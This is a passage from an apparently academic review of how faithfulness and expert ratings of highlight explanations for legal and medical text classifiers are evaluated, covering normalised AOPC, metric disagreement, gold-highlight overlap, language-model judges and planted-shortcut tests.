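The metrics are least reliable for the comparison that T.Y.S.S and colleagues made with ratings, between two models explained by the same method. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, demonstrate this with two simple models that add up the contributions of four features. The contributions are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in one model and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the other. The attributions are exactly these numbers, so they are perfectly faithful to both models. Removing the features in order of importance gives these drops in output:

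| Features removed | Drop, first model | Drop, second model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The second model gets the better comprehensiveness score only because it relies on fewer features. Its sufficiency score is also better, at 0.35 compared with 0.50 (lower is better). Normalising by the blank input doesn't help, since both models output 1 with all four features and 0 with none.

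Edin and colleagues instead search for the orders of removal that give the highest and lowest possible averages for each model and text. They then rescale the score so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, which gives both models in the example a perfect comprehensiveness of 1. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score before rescaling averaged about 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first model but poor for the second.

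The correction often changed which model ranked higher, but rarely changed the order of attribution methods within one model. For comprehensiveness on a dataset of news articles, the rank correlation between raw and corrected scores was 0.25 when comparing models and 0.90 when comparing methods. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies in leading venues that compare raw scores across models, including one by Chrysostomou and Aletras, and warn that these studies' conclusions may be wrong.

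The court classifiers may be an example. The deconfounded model's highlights covered longer stretches of text, so its output may depend on more words than the plain model's does. Raw metrics would then make its explanations look less faithful, even if integrated gradients described both models equally well. The correction would be slow here, because its running time grows with at least the square of the text's length. Edin and colleagues needed about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens. At that rate, a fact section of 2,764 words, the average in the Strasbourg cases that Xu and colleagues studied, would take about five hours.

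Some differences between models remain after the correction. With the best attribution method, two models trained on film reviews had corrected comprehensiveness scores of 0.75 and 0.44 on longer Yelp reviews. Edin and colleagues suspect that the lower-scoring model violates assumptions behind most attribution methods, such as the assumption that each word contributes independently.

### When the metrics disagree

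Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank attribution methods in opposite orders, even for a single model. In five of the seven datasets used by DeYoung and colleagues, simple gradients scored better than attention weights for comprehensiveness but worse for sufficiency. On film reviews, gradients scored 0.142 for comprehensiveness and attention scored 0.129, where higher is better. For sufficiency, where lower is better, gradients scored 0.112 and attention scored 0.097. These differences are small, and some may be due to chance.

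Larger disagreements can arise without any error. Suppose the facts describe a beating twice, and the classifier outputs 0.90 for the full text. One display marks the whole of the first report, and another marks only the word "beat" in both reports. The outputs are invented:

| Display | Output for highlights alone | Output without highlights | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
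|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole first report | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| "beat" in both reports | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The whole report is enough for the prediction but not necessary, because the second report remains. The word "beat" is closer to necessary but isn't enough.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third metric, infidelity, can each reverse the ranking given by another. Infidelity is the average squared difference, over many changes to the input, between the change in output that the attribution scores predict and the change that occurs. If "beat" has a score of 0.26 and "police" 0.17, removing both should lower the output by 0.43. If it falls by only 0.33, the squared error is 0.01. Infidelity tests the size of the scores, which a lawyer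 can't see if all the marked words have the same colour.

Shanklin and colleagues think more than one faithfulness metric can be right. On their account, faithfulness leaves open what an explanation claims about the model, which changes to the input bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. Whoever chooses a metric has to justify these choices for the intended use. For example, if a lawyer is shown the marked words as enough to produce the output, the relevant test is the sufficiency metric, whereas comprehensiveness is the relevant test if she is shown them as words without which the output would have been different. Most displays don't specify which claim is intended, and in that case a study should report both metrics.

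*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites tests by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method that one metric ranked highest often came last on another, and some metrics depended strongly on settings that their inventors hadn't documented. Pawar and colleagues compared rankings of factors by necessity and by sufficiency in two tasks. When eight models recommended financial advisers to clients, the two rankings matched only weakly, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.35. When the models judged the risk of prompts, the correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.87.

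When metrics disagree, the disagreement alone isn't enough to tell which one to trust, because nobody knows what the perfect explanation of a real prediction looks like. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, therefore construct cases where part of the correct explanation is known. For example, they ask a language model where a Welsh football club has its headquarters, and supply an invented passage that places them in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara" instead of the "Newport" it would give from memory, it must have used the passage, so a faithful method should highlight that passage. Integrated gradients and attention weights did poorly in most of these tests, and all four methods tested became less accurate as the passages grew longer. These tests show which passage the model used, but not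 how much each of the other words in it contributed.

### Overlap with gold highlights

Other automatic scores, such as precision@Oracle in the court study, compare a display with gold highlights. An expert marks the texts once, and a computer can then score any number of methods. Like expert ratings, these scores measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

DeYoung and colleagues use three versions. One combines the precision and recall of single tokens into an F1 score, their harmonic mean. For the invented sentence about the beating, where precision was 0.60 and recall 0.75:

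$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.75}{0.60 + 0.75} \approx 0.67$$

Another version compares whole passages and accepts partial matches. It divides the number of tokens that two passages share by the number that appear in at least one of them, and counts a match if the result exceeds 0.5. If the gold passage is "police beat the handcuffed applicant", a display that marks "beat the handcuffed" scores 3/5 = 0.6 and counts as a match, while one that marks only "police beat" scores 2/5 = 0.4 and doesn't.

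The remaining version uses the ranking of all the tokens and so needs no threshold. It summarises precision and recall at every possible cutoff. A common way to calculate this, average precision, takes the precision at each relevant token in the ranking. In the invented sentence, the lawyer's four relevant words, "beat", "police", "fainted" and "handcuffed", have ranks 1, 2, 4 and 6:

$$\text{average precision} = \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{1}{1} + \frac{2}{2} + \frac{3}{4} + \frac{4}{6}\right) \approx 0.85$$

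Overlap with the words people marked and faithfulness to the model can favour different methods on the same model. For film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues report an overlap ranking score of 0.417 for attention weights, 0.280 for LIME and 0.259 for random scores. LIME was hardly better than chance on this measure, but its comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness, was 0.187, compared with 0.129 for attention. If both results are sound, the model relied heavily on words that people hadn't marked.

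Wiegreffe and Marasović point out in their survey of highlight datasets that gold highlights can be incomplete because of the instructions annotators were given. The annotators of the film reviews didn't have to mark all the evidence, so an unmarked phrase may be just as relevant as a marked one. DeYoung and colleagues collected exhaustive highlights for some of their datasets, and for one, on clinical trials, they hired medical doctors to make them.

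In medical coding, one clear mention of hypertension justifies the code, so an annotator may stop there. If a record mentions hypertension four times, one display might mark only the first mention and another only the other three.

| Display | Precision, first mention marked as gold | Recall, first mention marked as gold | Precision, all four marked as gold | Recall, all four marked as gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
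| First mention | 100% | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| Other three | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% |

The first display appears perfect and the second worthless when scored against the incomplete gold highlights. Against complete ones, both have perfect precision and the second has three times the recall. Asking annotators to mark every mention solves this problem but takes much longer on records of several thousand words. A faster solution is for the annotator to mark one mention of each relevant fact and for software to find the others, so that a display gets credit for the fact whichever mention it highlights. The software would need to match "high blood pressure" to hypertension and exclude mentions that don't support the code, such as "no history of hypertension".

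## Where expert judgements and automatic metrics agree and disagree

Few studies collect expert judgements and automatic scores for the same explanations. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2022) reviewed 102 papers that apply or propose explanation methods for medical images and found that only 5% used both. Namazov and colleagues used both to evaluate two methods that extract passages from the facts of court cases. The legal expert preferred the method that scored better on the metrics, but rejected most of the passages it extracted.

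### Two extraction methods and their scores

Namazov and colleagues first collected new data from the Strasbourg court, because older datasets wrongly labelled many complaints "no violation" when the court had never decided them on the merits. In one older training set, only 652 of 3,549 "no violation" labels were correct. They took 1,573 cases with a violation and 1,573 without, and trained a classifier to tell them apart. It reached an F1 score of 0.77.

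One extraction method, MaRC, searches for a mask, which is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 with one number *λ* per token. The classifier receives a blend of the real text *x* and a blank text *b*. A second blend contains whatever the mask removes:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x + (1-\lambda) b \qquad\qquad \tilde{x}^{c} = (1-\lambda) x + \lambda b$$

MaRC adjusts the mask to minimise:

$$-L(\tilde{x}) + L(\tilde{x}^{c}) + \Omega_{\text{length}} + \Omega_{\text{scatter}}$$

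*L* is the log-likelihood of the class that the classifier predicted for the full text. The first term favours extracts that preserve the prediction on their own, and the second favours extracts whose removal weakens it. The last two terms discourage long masks and scattered words.

The other method, ISR, adapts Chrysostomou and Aletras's technique for rationales of flexible length. For each case, it combines seven ways of scoring tokens, including integrated gradients, attention weights, LIME and random scores, with several extract lengths. It keeps uninterrupted runs of at least five tokens with above-average scores. It then chooses the extract whose removal changes the classifier's output most.

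The table shows the scores of both methods alongside those of random extracts and some of ISR's components. The last two columns show the classifier's F1 score on the true outcomes when it receives only the extracts, or only the rest of the text.

| Extracts | Normalised sufficiency (higher is better) | Normalised comprehensiveness (higher is better) | F1, extracts alone (higher is better) | F1, without extracts (lower is better) |
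|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Attention scaled by gradients | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

MaRC scores highest on both faithfulness metrics. ISR is clearly better than random extracts for comprehensiveness but hardly better for sufficiency. This is largely because MaRC optimises almost the same quantities that the two metrics measure. ISR selects extracts by the effect of removing them, which is what comprehensiveness measures, and does not test the extracts on their own. MaRC's high scores therefore show that its optimisation succeeded. They are weaker evidence that the classifier relied on these passages in the full text, because a search over hundreds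 of tokens can find combinations that happen to produce the same output.

The amount of marked text doesn't explain MaRC's lead over ISR. On the 334 test cases, MaRC produced an average of 29 extracts per case, each about 18 tokens long, for a total of roughly 520 tokens. ISR produced an average of 45 extracts of about 13 tokens, or roughly 570 in total, so it had the slight advantage that marking more text usually brings.

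The F1 scores are less favourable to MaRC. With MaRC's extracts alone, F1 falls from 0.77 to 0.58. Because the two outcomes are equally common in the data, the predicted class must have changed in at least a tenth of the cases. With attention weights, which appear no better than chance on normalised sufficiency, F1 is still 0.73. Namazov and colleagues point out that F1 is based on the assigned labels, whereas the faithfulness metrics are based on the classifier's confidence.

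They also ran the remove-and-retrain test (ROAR), which controls for length by removing the same share of tokens for every method. Attention weights did best, and ISR did better than MaRC, the reverse of their order on the normalised metrics. ROAR measures something different because it trains new classifiers, but a reader who had seen only this test would have expected the lawyers to prefer ISR.

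Integrated gradients scored about the same as random extracts on both faithfulness metrics. T.Y.S.S and colleagues used this method for the displays their expert rated. Their classifiers were different, so the result may not carry over, but it gives some reason to doubt that those displays were faithful.

### What the legal experts saw

Four legal experts wrote the guidelines for the human evaluation using the twelve pilot decisions. For the main study, Namazov and colleagues chose ten cases that neither participating expert knew. Five cases involved a violation of only Article 6 (fair trial), and the other five involved a violation of only Article 8 (private and family life).

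Expert A read the facts, knowing which article the court had found violated, and marked the passages that supported this outcome. Expert B then judged three sets of extracts for each case, from MaRC, ISR and expert A. She saw only the extracts and answered two yes-or-no questions about each set:

- **Support.** Do the extracts, taken together, support the existence of a violation? The guidelines told her not to consider whether any information was missing.
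- **Sufficiency.** Do they contain more or less all the information needed to infer that the violation occurred?

MaRC's extracts failed on both questions in seven of the ten cases, and ISR's failed on both in nine, mainly because expert B couldn't make sense of them. The extracts included nouns without verbs, clauses without subjects and stray dates. In a case about two children taken from Spain to Hungary, expert A chose the full account of how the mother left with them. MaRC's version of the same events included the fragment "ibiza alone . b . went to hungary".

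ISR's extracts from *Malayevy v. Russia*, a dispute over a flat, are even harder to follow, and Expert B described them as random words. But 14 of the 25 contain a paragraph number. A typical one is "family . 12 . on 15", which joins the last word of paragraph 11 to the start of paragraph 12. Paragraph numbers were also a shortcut in the data of T.Y.S.S and colleagues, and the classifier here may have used the same one. If so, the extracts faithfully show a bad reason for its prediction. Alternatively, some of ISR's scoring methods may favour full stops and numbers, and Expert B's verdict doesn't help decide between the two explanations.

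Before the main study, the experts also judged single extracts from five other cases.

| Method | Extracts | Supportive, by majority vote | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 159 | 13 (8%) | 0.73 |
| ISR | 170 | 8 (5%) | 0.53 |

Pairs of experts probably agreed on about 96% of the extracts from each method, and alpha is lower for ISR because supportive extracts were rarer. If 8% of the ratings for MaRC were "supportive", two experts rating at random would disagree about 15% of the time, and an alpha of 0.73 implies that they actually disagreed about 4% of the time. For ISR, the disagreement expected by chance is 9%, and an alpha of 0.53 again implies about 4%.

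Namazov and colleagues dropped this question from the main study because single extracts revealed too little about the outcome. They had also planned for experts to judge sufficiency again after reading the whole decision, but found that this added too little information. So the agreement figures apply to a question the main study didn't use. They show that these experts could apply a shared standard to small pieces of text, but they don't show how often other experts would have agreed with expert B about whole sets.

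### What ten cases can support

MaRC did better than ISR both on the metrics and in Expert B's judgement, but the expert's preference rests on very few cases. MaRC's extracts passed at least one question in three cases and ISR's in one. The sign test gives p = 0.50 if ISR's success was in one of the same three cases (MaRC better in two, worse in none) and p = 0.63 if it was in a different case (MaRC better in three, worse in one). Expert B's verdicts would therefore be unsurprising even if lawyers in general had no preference between the methods.

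The high failure rates are better supported. The 95% confidence interval for the share of cases in which extracts fail both questions is about 35% to 93% for MaRC and 55% to almost 100% for ISR. These intervals account only for the small number of cases, and a more lenient lawyer might have accepted more extracts. Namazov and colleagues say that costs of thousands of euros limited them to ten cases. Each decision took an expert about an hour during training, so a second judge for the 20 sets of machine extracts might have added about 20 hours. This would have shown how much the results depended on expert B.

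Namazov and colleagues conclude from the low acceptance rates and high faithfulness scores that the classifier's reasons for predicting violations differ substantially from a lawyer's. This is plausible, but the evidence also fits other explanations. The classifier might use a whole sentence about an eviction while the extraction method marks only five tokens of it, so a lawyer would reject the fragment even though the classifier's reason was sound. MaRC's optimisation might also have found fragments that preserve the classifier's output but aren't what it used in the full text. Even the best method, with a normalised sufficiency of 0.61, leaves 39% of the classifier's gain over a blank text unexplained.

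A random control would have helped to show whether the problem with MaRC's extracts was their content or their fragmentation. If expert B had also judged whole paragraphs chosen at random, with the same total length as MaRC's extracts, and accepted them in five of ten cases, the random paragraphs would have done better than MaRC, and the main fault of MaRC's extracts would be that they were fragmented. If she had accepted none of the random paragraphs, the three cases in which MaRC passed at least one question would be more impressive. Random fragments of the same lengths as MaRC's would also show whether the method finds better fragments than chance.

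Expert A's passages serve as the study's upper control. Namazov and colleagues report that these were far more sufficient than the machine extracts, but not how many of them expert B accepted. Expert B could also tell the sources apart at a glance, because expert A's passages kept their capital letters and normal spacing, while the machine extracts were in lower case, with spaces before the full stops and a placeholder for some punctuation. Restoring the original spelling and spacing would have been an easy way to remove one reason to reject the machine extracts, although their broken sentences would have remained another.

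All ten cases ended in a violation, so expert B never judged extracts from a case without one. This would matter more if she had accepted most of the extracts, since an expert who always answers "yes" would look well informed in such a sample. The metrics, however, appear to be averages over the whole test set, in which about half the cases had no violation. Researchers would need to publish metric scores and expert verdicts for the same cases to show whether the metrics predict an expert's verdict on individual cases.

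The firmest conclusion is that these extracts are poor explanations for lawyers, even if they are faithful. A lawyer who received only the extracts usually couldn't tell that the court had found a violation.

### Correlations in three other studies

Ranking two methods shows very little about how closely human judgements follow metrics. Other researchers have calculated correlations over many explanations. Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, studied highlighted words in film reviews and newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism. Jin and colleagues asked neurosurgeons to rate heat maps for a network that grades brain tumours. *Governing Clinical AI Deployment* compared its three physicians' ratings of 50 written explanations with a computed explainability score.

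| Study | Human judgement | Automatic score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen | Share of five crowd workers who guess the classifier's output from the highlighted text | Average drop in probability as the ten top-ranked words are deleted | -0.16 to 0.37, depending on the texts |
| Jin and colleagues | Six neurosurgeons' ratings of how closely a heat map matches their clinical judgement | Share of the map's importance inside the tumour | 0.43 |
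| Jin and colleagues | The same ratings | Overlap between the map and the tumour outline | 0.26 |
| *Governing Clinical AI Deployment* | Three physicians' ratings of usefulness, from 1 to 5 | Weighted sum of six measures, most of them computed from the explanation's wording | -0.15 |

None of these correlations is high enough for a metric to replace human judgement. Jayaram and Allaway found similarly weak correlations in their study of newspaper comments, though the reasons differ from study to study.

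#### People who guess the output

Only Nguyen compared human judgements directly with a faithfulness metric. Crowd workers saw a whole text with 10 or 20 highlighted words and guessed what a neural network had predicted, knowing that it could be wrong. This unusual task tests whether highlights help people understand the model, whereas asking people to rate the highlights tests whether they look right. Nguyen collected 8,100 guesses about film reviews and 7,200 about newsgroup posts.

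The table compares the workers' accuracy on film reviews with the deletion metric for the same network. Each figure is an average over the test texts Nguyen used for that measure.

| Highlighted words | Drop in probability | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.008 | 52% |
| LIME, 500 samples | 0.213 | 80% |
| LIME, 5,000 samples | 0.243 | 85% |
| Deletion of single words | 0.244 | 87% |
| Gradient | 0.244 | 85% |

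On all the measures, random words score far worse than any real method, and LIME improves when it uses more samples. The three best methods score almost equally, so the measures can't separate them. Nguyen also replaced some of the gradient method's ten words with random ones. When eight of the ten were random, the drop in probability fell from 0.263 to 0.041, and correct guesses on favourable reviews that the network had classified correctly fell from 94% to 74%. People and metrics thus agree about large differences in quality, so studies that include very bad displays will tend to report higher correlations than studies that compare only good ones.

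Correlations for individual texts were weaker. They were highest when the network was wrong, at 0.29 and 0.37 for the two kinds of error on film reviews, compared with about 0.15 for correct predictions. Workers can often guess a correct prediction from the review alone, but they need the highlights to guess a wrong one. A comparison of metrics with human judgement should therefore include enough wrong predictions and report them separately.

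The classifier's confidence also weakens the correlation between the deletion score and human accuracy. A confident prediction stays the same after several words are deleted, so its deletion score is low. In the film reviews, the correlation between confidence and the deletion score was about -0.87 for the better methods. But workers guessed confident predictions more accurately. In a regression that adjusted for confidence and the type of prediction, an increase of 0.1 in the deletion score was associated with about 5 percentage points more correct guesses. The regression explained only 13% of the variation in accuracy, partly because five guesses per text give a very rough estimate of accuracy.

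Some of the remaining disagreement is real. In one e-mail from the atheism newsgroup, the highlighted words included "thank", "mail", "discussions" and "seminary". The network had confidently and wrongly assigned the e-mail to the Christianity newsgroup, because such words were more common there. Deleting only a few of them changed the prediction, so the highlights scored well on the metric. The workers read an e-mail that was clearly about atheism, saw words that meant little to them, and guessed wrong. A lawyer who sees "March" highlighted has a similar problem, because the highlight can be accurate without telling her which outcome it supports. Nguyen suggests also showing words that count against the prediction, or how often each word occurs in each class.

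#### Doctors who disagree with each other

Jin and colleagues showed the neurosurgeons three-dimensional heat maps from 16 attribution methods, for one scan the network had graded correctly and one it had graded incorrectly. The correlation of 0.43 in the table is between the neurosurgeons' ratings and plausibility metrics, which use tumour outlines to represent where doctors expect the evidence to be. It is surprising that the correlation is not higher, because both are supposed to measure nearly the same thing.

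The published correlation of 0.43 is low partly because the neurosurgeons hardly agreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.16). If alpha is the reliability of one doctor's rating, and all six rated each map, the Spearman-Brown formula gives their average rating a reliability of 0.53. Even a metric that matched the doctors' shared opinion perfectly would then correlate with their average rating at only about 0.73, the square root of 0.53. Dividing 0.43 by 0.73 gives an estimated correlation of 0.59 without this noise, so the published figure probably understates how well the metric captures the doctors' shared opinion.

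The metrics also left out some of what the doctors cared about. Each scan consisted of four types of MRI image, and one doctor reported spending 90% of the reading time on a single type, T1C. A doctor gave 75 out of 100 instead of full marks to a map that located the tumour well on another type, FLAIR, because the doctor thought the map should have prioritised T1C. If the network really relied on FLAIR, that doctor was marking down a faithful map. Jin and colleagues built this preference into their main plausibility metric by giving more weight to image types that matter more to the network's accuracy. The weighted metric had the same correlation with the ratings, 0.43, as a simpler version without the weights.

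For faithfulness, Jin and colleagues removed the highlighted regions step by step and measured how much faster the network's accuracy fell than after random removal. They published this score and the average rating for each method, but no correlation between the two. Calculated from these averages, the correlation is about -0.2. With only 16 methods, a 95% confidence interval runs from about -0.6 to 0.3, so the data fit anything from a strong negative relationship to a weak positive one. Single methods illustrate how far the measures can diverge:

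| Method | Doctors' average rating (0 to 1) | Removal score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.7 | 0.29 |
| Gradient | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| LIME | 0.1 | 0.37 |

The doctors rated simple gradients among the best methods, although removing the regions this method marked reduced the network's performance hardly more than removing random ones. LIME had the highest removal score of all 16 methods and one of the lowest ratings. Choosing a method by the doctors' ratings would lead to nearly the opposite choice from choosing by removal score, although SmoothGrad does fairly well on both.

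#### A score that never consults the model

In *Governing Clinical AI Deployment*, the computed score had a correlation of -0.15 with the average of three physicians' ratings of overall usefulness, with a confidence interval from about -0.41 to 0.14. Noise can't explain this result, because the physicians' ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.69, which gives their average a reliability of about 0.87. The correlation was also close to zero for each physician separately and for all seven qualities they rated.

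The score's largest component, weighted at 25%, measures how many words an explanation shares with the patient's data. Other components count causal terms, clinical keywords and expressions of uncertainty. The faithfulness component, weighted at 10%, was zero for every explanation because the software never received the model it was supposed to test.

The table shows three of the five levels that the explanations were meant to cover.

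| Planned level | Planned score | Actual score | Physicians' average rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.80 | 0.31 | 3.30 |
| Poor | 0.25 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Boilerplate | 0.12 | 0.21 | 1.07 |

The physicians gave the lowest possible rating to every explanation in the "poor" group, which had the highest automatic scores. These explanations repeated the patient's data word for word, which raised their scores whether or not the medical claims were correct. Some claims were clearly wrong. Besides the fault that made sodium a risk factor for almost everyone, one template described normal or low temperatures as fever.

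*Governing Clinical AI Deployment* acknowledges that the physicians knew each patient's outcome and whether the prediction was correct, which may have influenced their ratings. It also notes that the study can't show whether the score would match physicians' opinions of explanations without such faults. Even if it would, an automatic score that misses a false claim about fever can't replace a physician's judgement.

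The three physicians also rated whether each explanation reflected the model's actual reasoning, and they agreed quite well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.73. However, the case materials did not show them how the model weighed its inputs, so their agreement shows that they formed similar impressions, which could all be wrong.

### Language models as judges

Because experts are expensive and metrics don't match their judgements, researchers have tried using language models as judges. Namazov and colleagues gave three open-weight models the 30 sets of extracts that expert B had judged. In one version the models received only instructions, and in another they also received expert B's answers and comments for the four other cases under the same article. The table shows Cohen's kappa between each model and expert B.

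| Model | Sufficiency, no examples | Sufficiency, four examples | Support, no examples | Support, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral (8×7B) | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 (27B) | -0.03 | 0.20 | -0.23 | 0.15 |

The highest kappa, 0.40, has a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.71. Namazov and colleagues also tried more formally worded comments, which brings the total to 18 kappas. Only two of the 18 intervals lie entirely above zero, and the intervals may be too narrow because the 30 sets come from only ten cases. Examples of expert B's judgements improved Gemma's agreement but reduced Llama's.

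Agreement on support may be low partly because the instructions differed. Expert B judged whether the extracts supported the claim that there was a violation, while the prompt told the models to answer "support" if the extracts established a connection between the article and the facts of the case. Extracts about a family dispute can show that Article 8 is relevant without suggesting that the state violated it. For sufficiency, the prompt was closer to the expert's question, and agreement was mostly higher.

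The models' ratings sometimes matched each other much more closely than they matched the expert's. For sufficiency with formally worded examples, kappa between Mixtral and Gemma was 0.87, but their kappas with expert B were only 0.19 and 0.21. Treating agreement among several language models as a sign of quality would have been badly misleading here.

Even a higher kappa could have a trivial explanation. Suppose that expert B found all ten of expert A's sets sufficient, along with three from MaRC and one from ISR. A program that answers "sufficient" whenever the text has normal capitalization would then agree with expert B on 26 of the 30 sets, for a kappa of 0.73, without using any legal knowledge. A test of language-model judges should compare them with a simple rule like this one, and should also report agreement for the machine extracts alone.

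Namazov and colleagues chose open-weight models so that others could reproduce the results. These models date from around 2024, and language models have improved greatly since, so the low kappas are a poor guide to what a current model could do. The problems with the sample and the prompt would remain with any model.

Miok, Škrlj and colleagues (2025), in *TT-XAI*, report a more favourable result. They studied models that read discharge notes of patients with kidney stones and explain why a hospital stay was long. Their method first extracts clinical keywords from the notes. They compared explanations with and without these keywords in three ways, and all three favoured the keywords:

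| Evaluation | What it evaluated | Without keywords | With keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion test, 20 patients (lower is better) | LIME highlights for a classifier | 0.742 | 0.668 |
| Llama 3 (70B), 20 patients (1 to 5) | Reasoning written by a language model | 3.86 | 4.01 |
| Three medical specialists, 10 patients (1 to 5) | Short summaries of such reasoning | 2.58 | 3.15 |

Miok and colleagues treat this as agreement between automatic and human evaluation, but the three evaluations covered different material. The deletion test applies to highlights that were shown to neither the specialists nor Llama 3. The specialists saw summaries written by Llama 3, while Llama 3 rated the longer originals. The three results could therefore agree even if no automatic score predicted a specialist's opinion of any particular explanation.

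The gains are also uneven. Llama 3's scores rose by only 0.15, with standard deviations of about 1.5. One specialist's average rose by 1.45, another's rose by 0.38 and the third's fell by 0.12, so the first specialist accounts for about 85% of the group's average gain. The language model's scores also averaged about a point higher than the specialists'. Anyone who uses such a model to judge whether explanations are good enough, rather than which of two kinds is better, would need to correct for this difference.

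### A language model as the explainer

A language model can also produce the highlights. Lokker (2026), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, tested GPT-4o on explaining a classifier that reads descriptions of medical studies and predicts whether their methods are rigorous. The test used 200 studies, chosen so that the classifier's predicted probabilities of rigour were spread evenly from very low to very high.

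GPT-4o first masked each token separately and received the classifier's new output. Over ten more rounds, it masked combinations of tokens it selected, and then it assigned a score to every token. In one version it was given only the tokens' positions, while in the other it was also given the words and the criteria that human appraisers use to decide whether a study is rigorous.

The faithfulness metric was the average change in the classifier's output as tokens were masked in order of their scores. Changes in the direction the scores implied counted as positive.

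| Explainer | Change in output (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.225 |
| SHAP, a Shapley method | 0.222 |
| GPT-4o with words and criteria | 0.029 |
| GPT-4o with positions only | 0.025 |

GPT-4o did far worse than the standard methods, although it had already received the effect of masking each token in the first round and could have produced ordinary deletion scores by copying those effects. Its scores barely correlated with those of SHAP and integrated gradients (at most 0.032). Knowing what makes a study rigorous hardly helped, because the task was to find out what the classifier used.

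SHAP and integrated gradients did equally well on the metric, but their attribution scores correlated at only 0.367. Two methods can therefore be equally faithful by a deletion test and still highlight different words, and an expert may strongly prefer one of them. When two methods score equally well on metrics, expert ratings are a sensible way to choose between them.

The Lokker study used no human raters, so it can't show whether experts would have noticed how unfaithful GPT-4o's scores were. In the radiology study described earlier, three radiologists clearly preferred clues named by GPT-3.5 to highlights from integrated gradients. The two studies used different models and tasks, but together they are a good reason to run a deletion test on any explanation written by a language model, however highly experts rate it.

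## Tests that show what ratings cannot

Expert ratings do not show whether an attribution method reveals what a model uses, whether a model relies on a particular word, or whether highlights help people understand the model or make better decisions. Researchers can test each of these directly, but testing understanding and decisions takes more of the experts' time than rating does.

### Planting a shortcut

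With a real classifier, nobody knows which words a faithful display should mark. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, avoid this problem by training classifiers whose most important words they know in advance. The simplest version works like this:

1. Invent two tokens that occur nowhere in the data, such as #0 and #1.
2. Copy some of the texts and insert one of the tokens at a random place in each copy. Label the copy negative for #0 and positive for #1, whatever the text says. Add the copies to the training data, which grows by 20%.
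3. Train one classifier on the enlarged data and another of the same design on the original data.
4. Check that the classifier trained on the enlarged data has learned the shortcut.
5. Use an attribution method to rank the words in new texts that contain a planted token.
6. Count how often the planted token comes top.

The check in the fourth step is essential. On test texts that all contained the shortcut, the classifiers trained on enlarged data were right at least 99.7% of the time, while those trained on the original data were right 50% of the time, no better than chance. Nothing else in these texts predicted the label, so the planted tokens must have determined the output of the classifiers trained on enlarged data.

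Bastings and colleagues ran the test on film-review sentences, full film reviews and Wikipedia comments. Their models were BERT, a widely used language model, and an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text in sequence. The table shows how often the planted token ranked first.

| Method | Model | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews | Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | LSTM | 100% | 99% | 100% |
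| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | BERT | 29% | 59% | 41% |
| Integrated gradients, mask-token baseline | BERT | 71% | 99% | 69% |
| Size of the gradient | LSTM | 95% | 100% | 37% |
| Size of the gradient | BERT | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | BERT | 98% | 99% | 100% |

Integrated gradients with a zero baseline found the token almost every time in the LSTM but missed it more than half the time in BERT, except in full film reviews. A plain gradient did much better on BERT, although integrated gradients was designed to correct the plain gradient's faults. The gradient gives a list of numbers for each token, and the result depends on how they are combined. The table uses the square root of the sum of their squares. Averaging the numbers instead reduced the result for BERT from 99% to about 41%, presumably because positive and negative numbers cancel out.

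T.Y.S.S and colleagues also used integrated gradients. If their court classifiers behave like BERT in this respect, the displays their expert rated could often have left out a word such as "March" even when the prediction depended on it. The shares in the table can serve as rough estimates of *f*, the share of faithful displays in the earlier calculation with invented probabilities. In that calculation, the probability that the model uses evidence starts at 0.5. A high rating raises it to only 0.59 if 29% of the displays are faithful, but to 0.89 if 99% are.

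A method that finds single words may miss combinations. In other versions of the test, the label depended on two planted tokens together, or on their order. Bastings and colleagues also put one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that the token did not predict the label by itself. For BERT, integrated gradients with the mask-token baseline ranked only 47% to 71% of the planted tokens in the top two places, compared with 87% to 100% for the size of the gradient.

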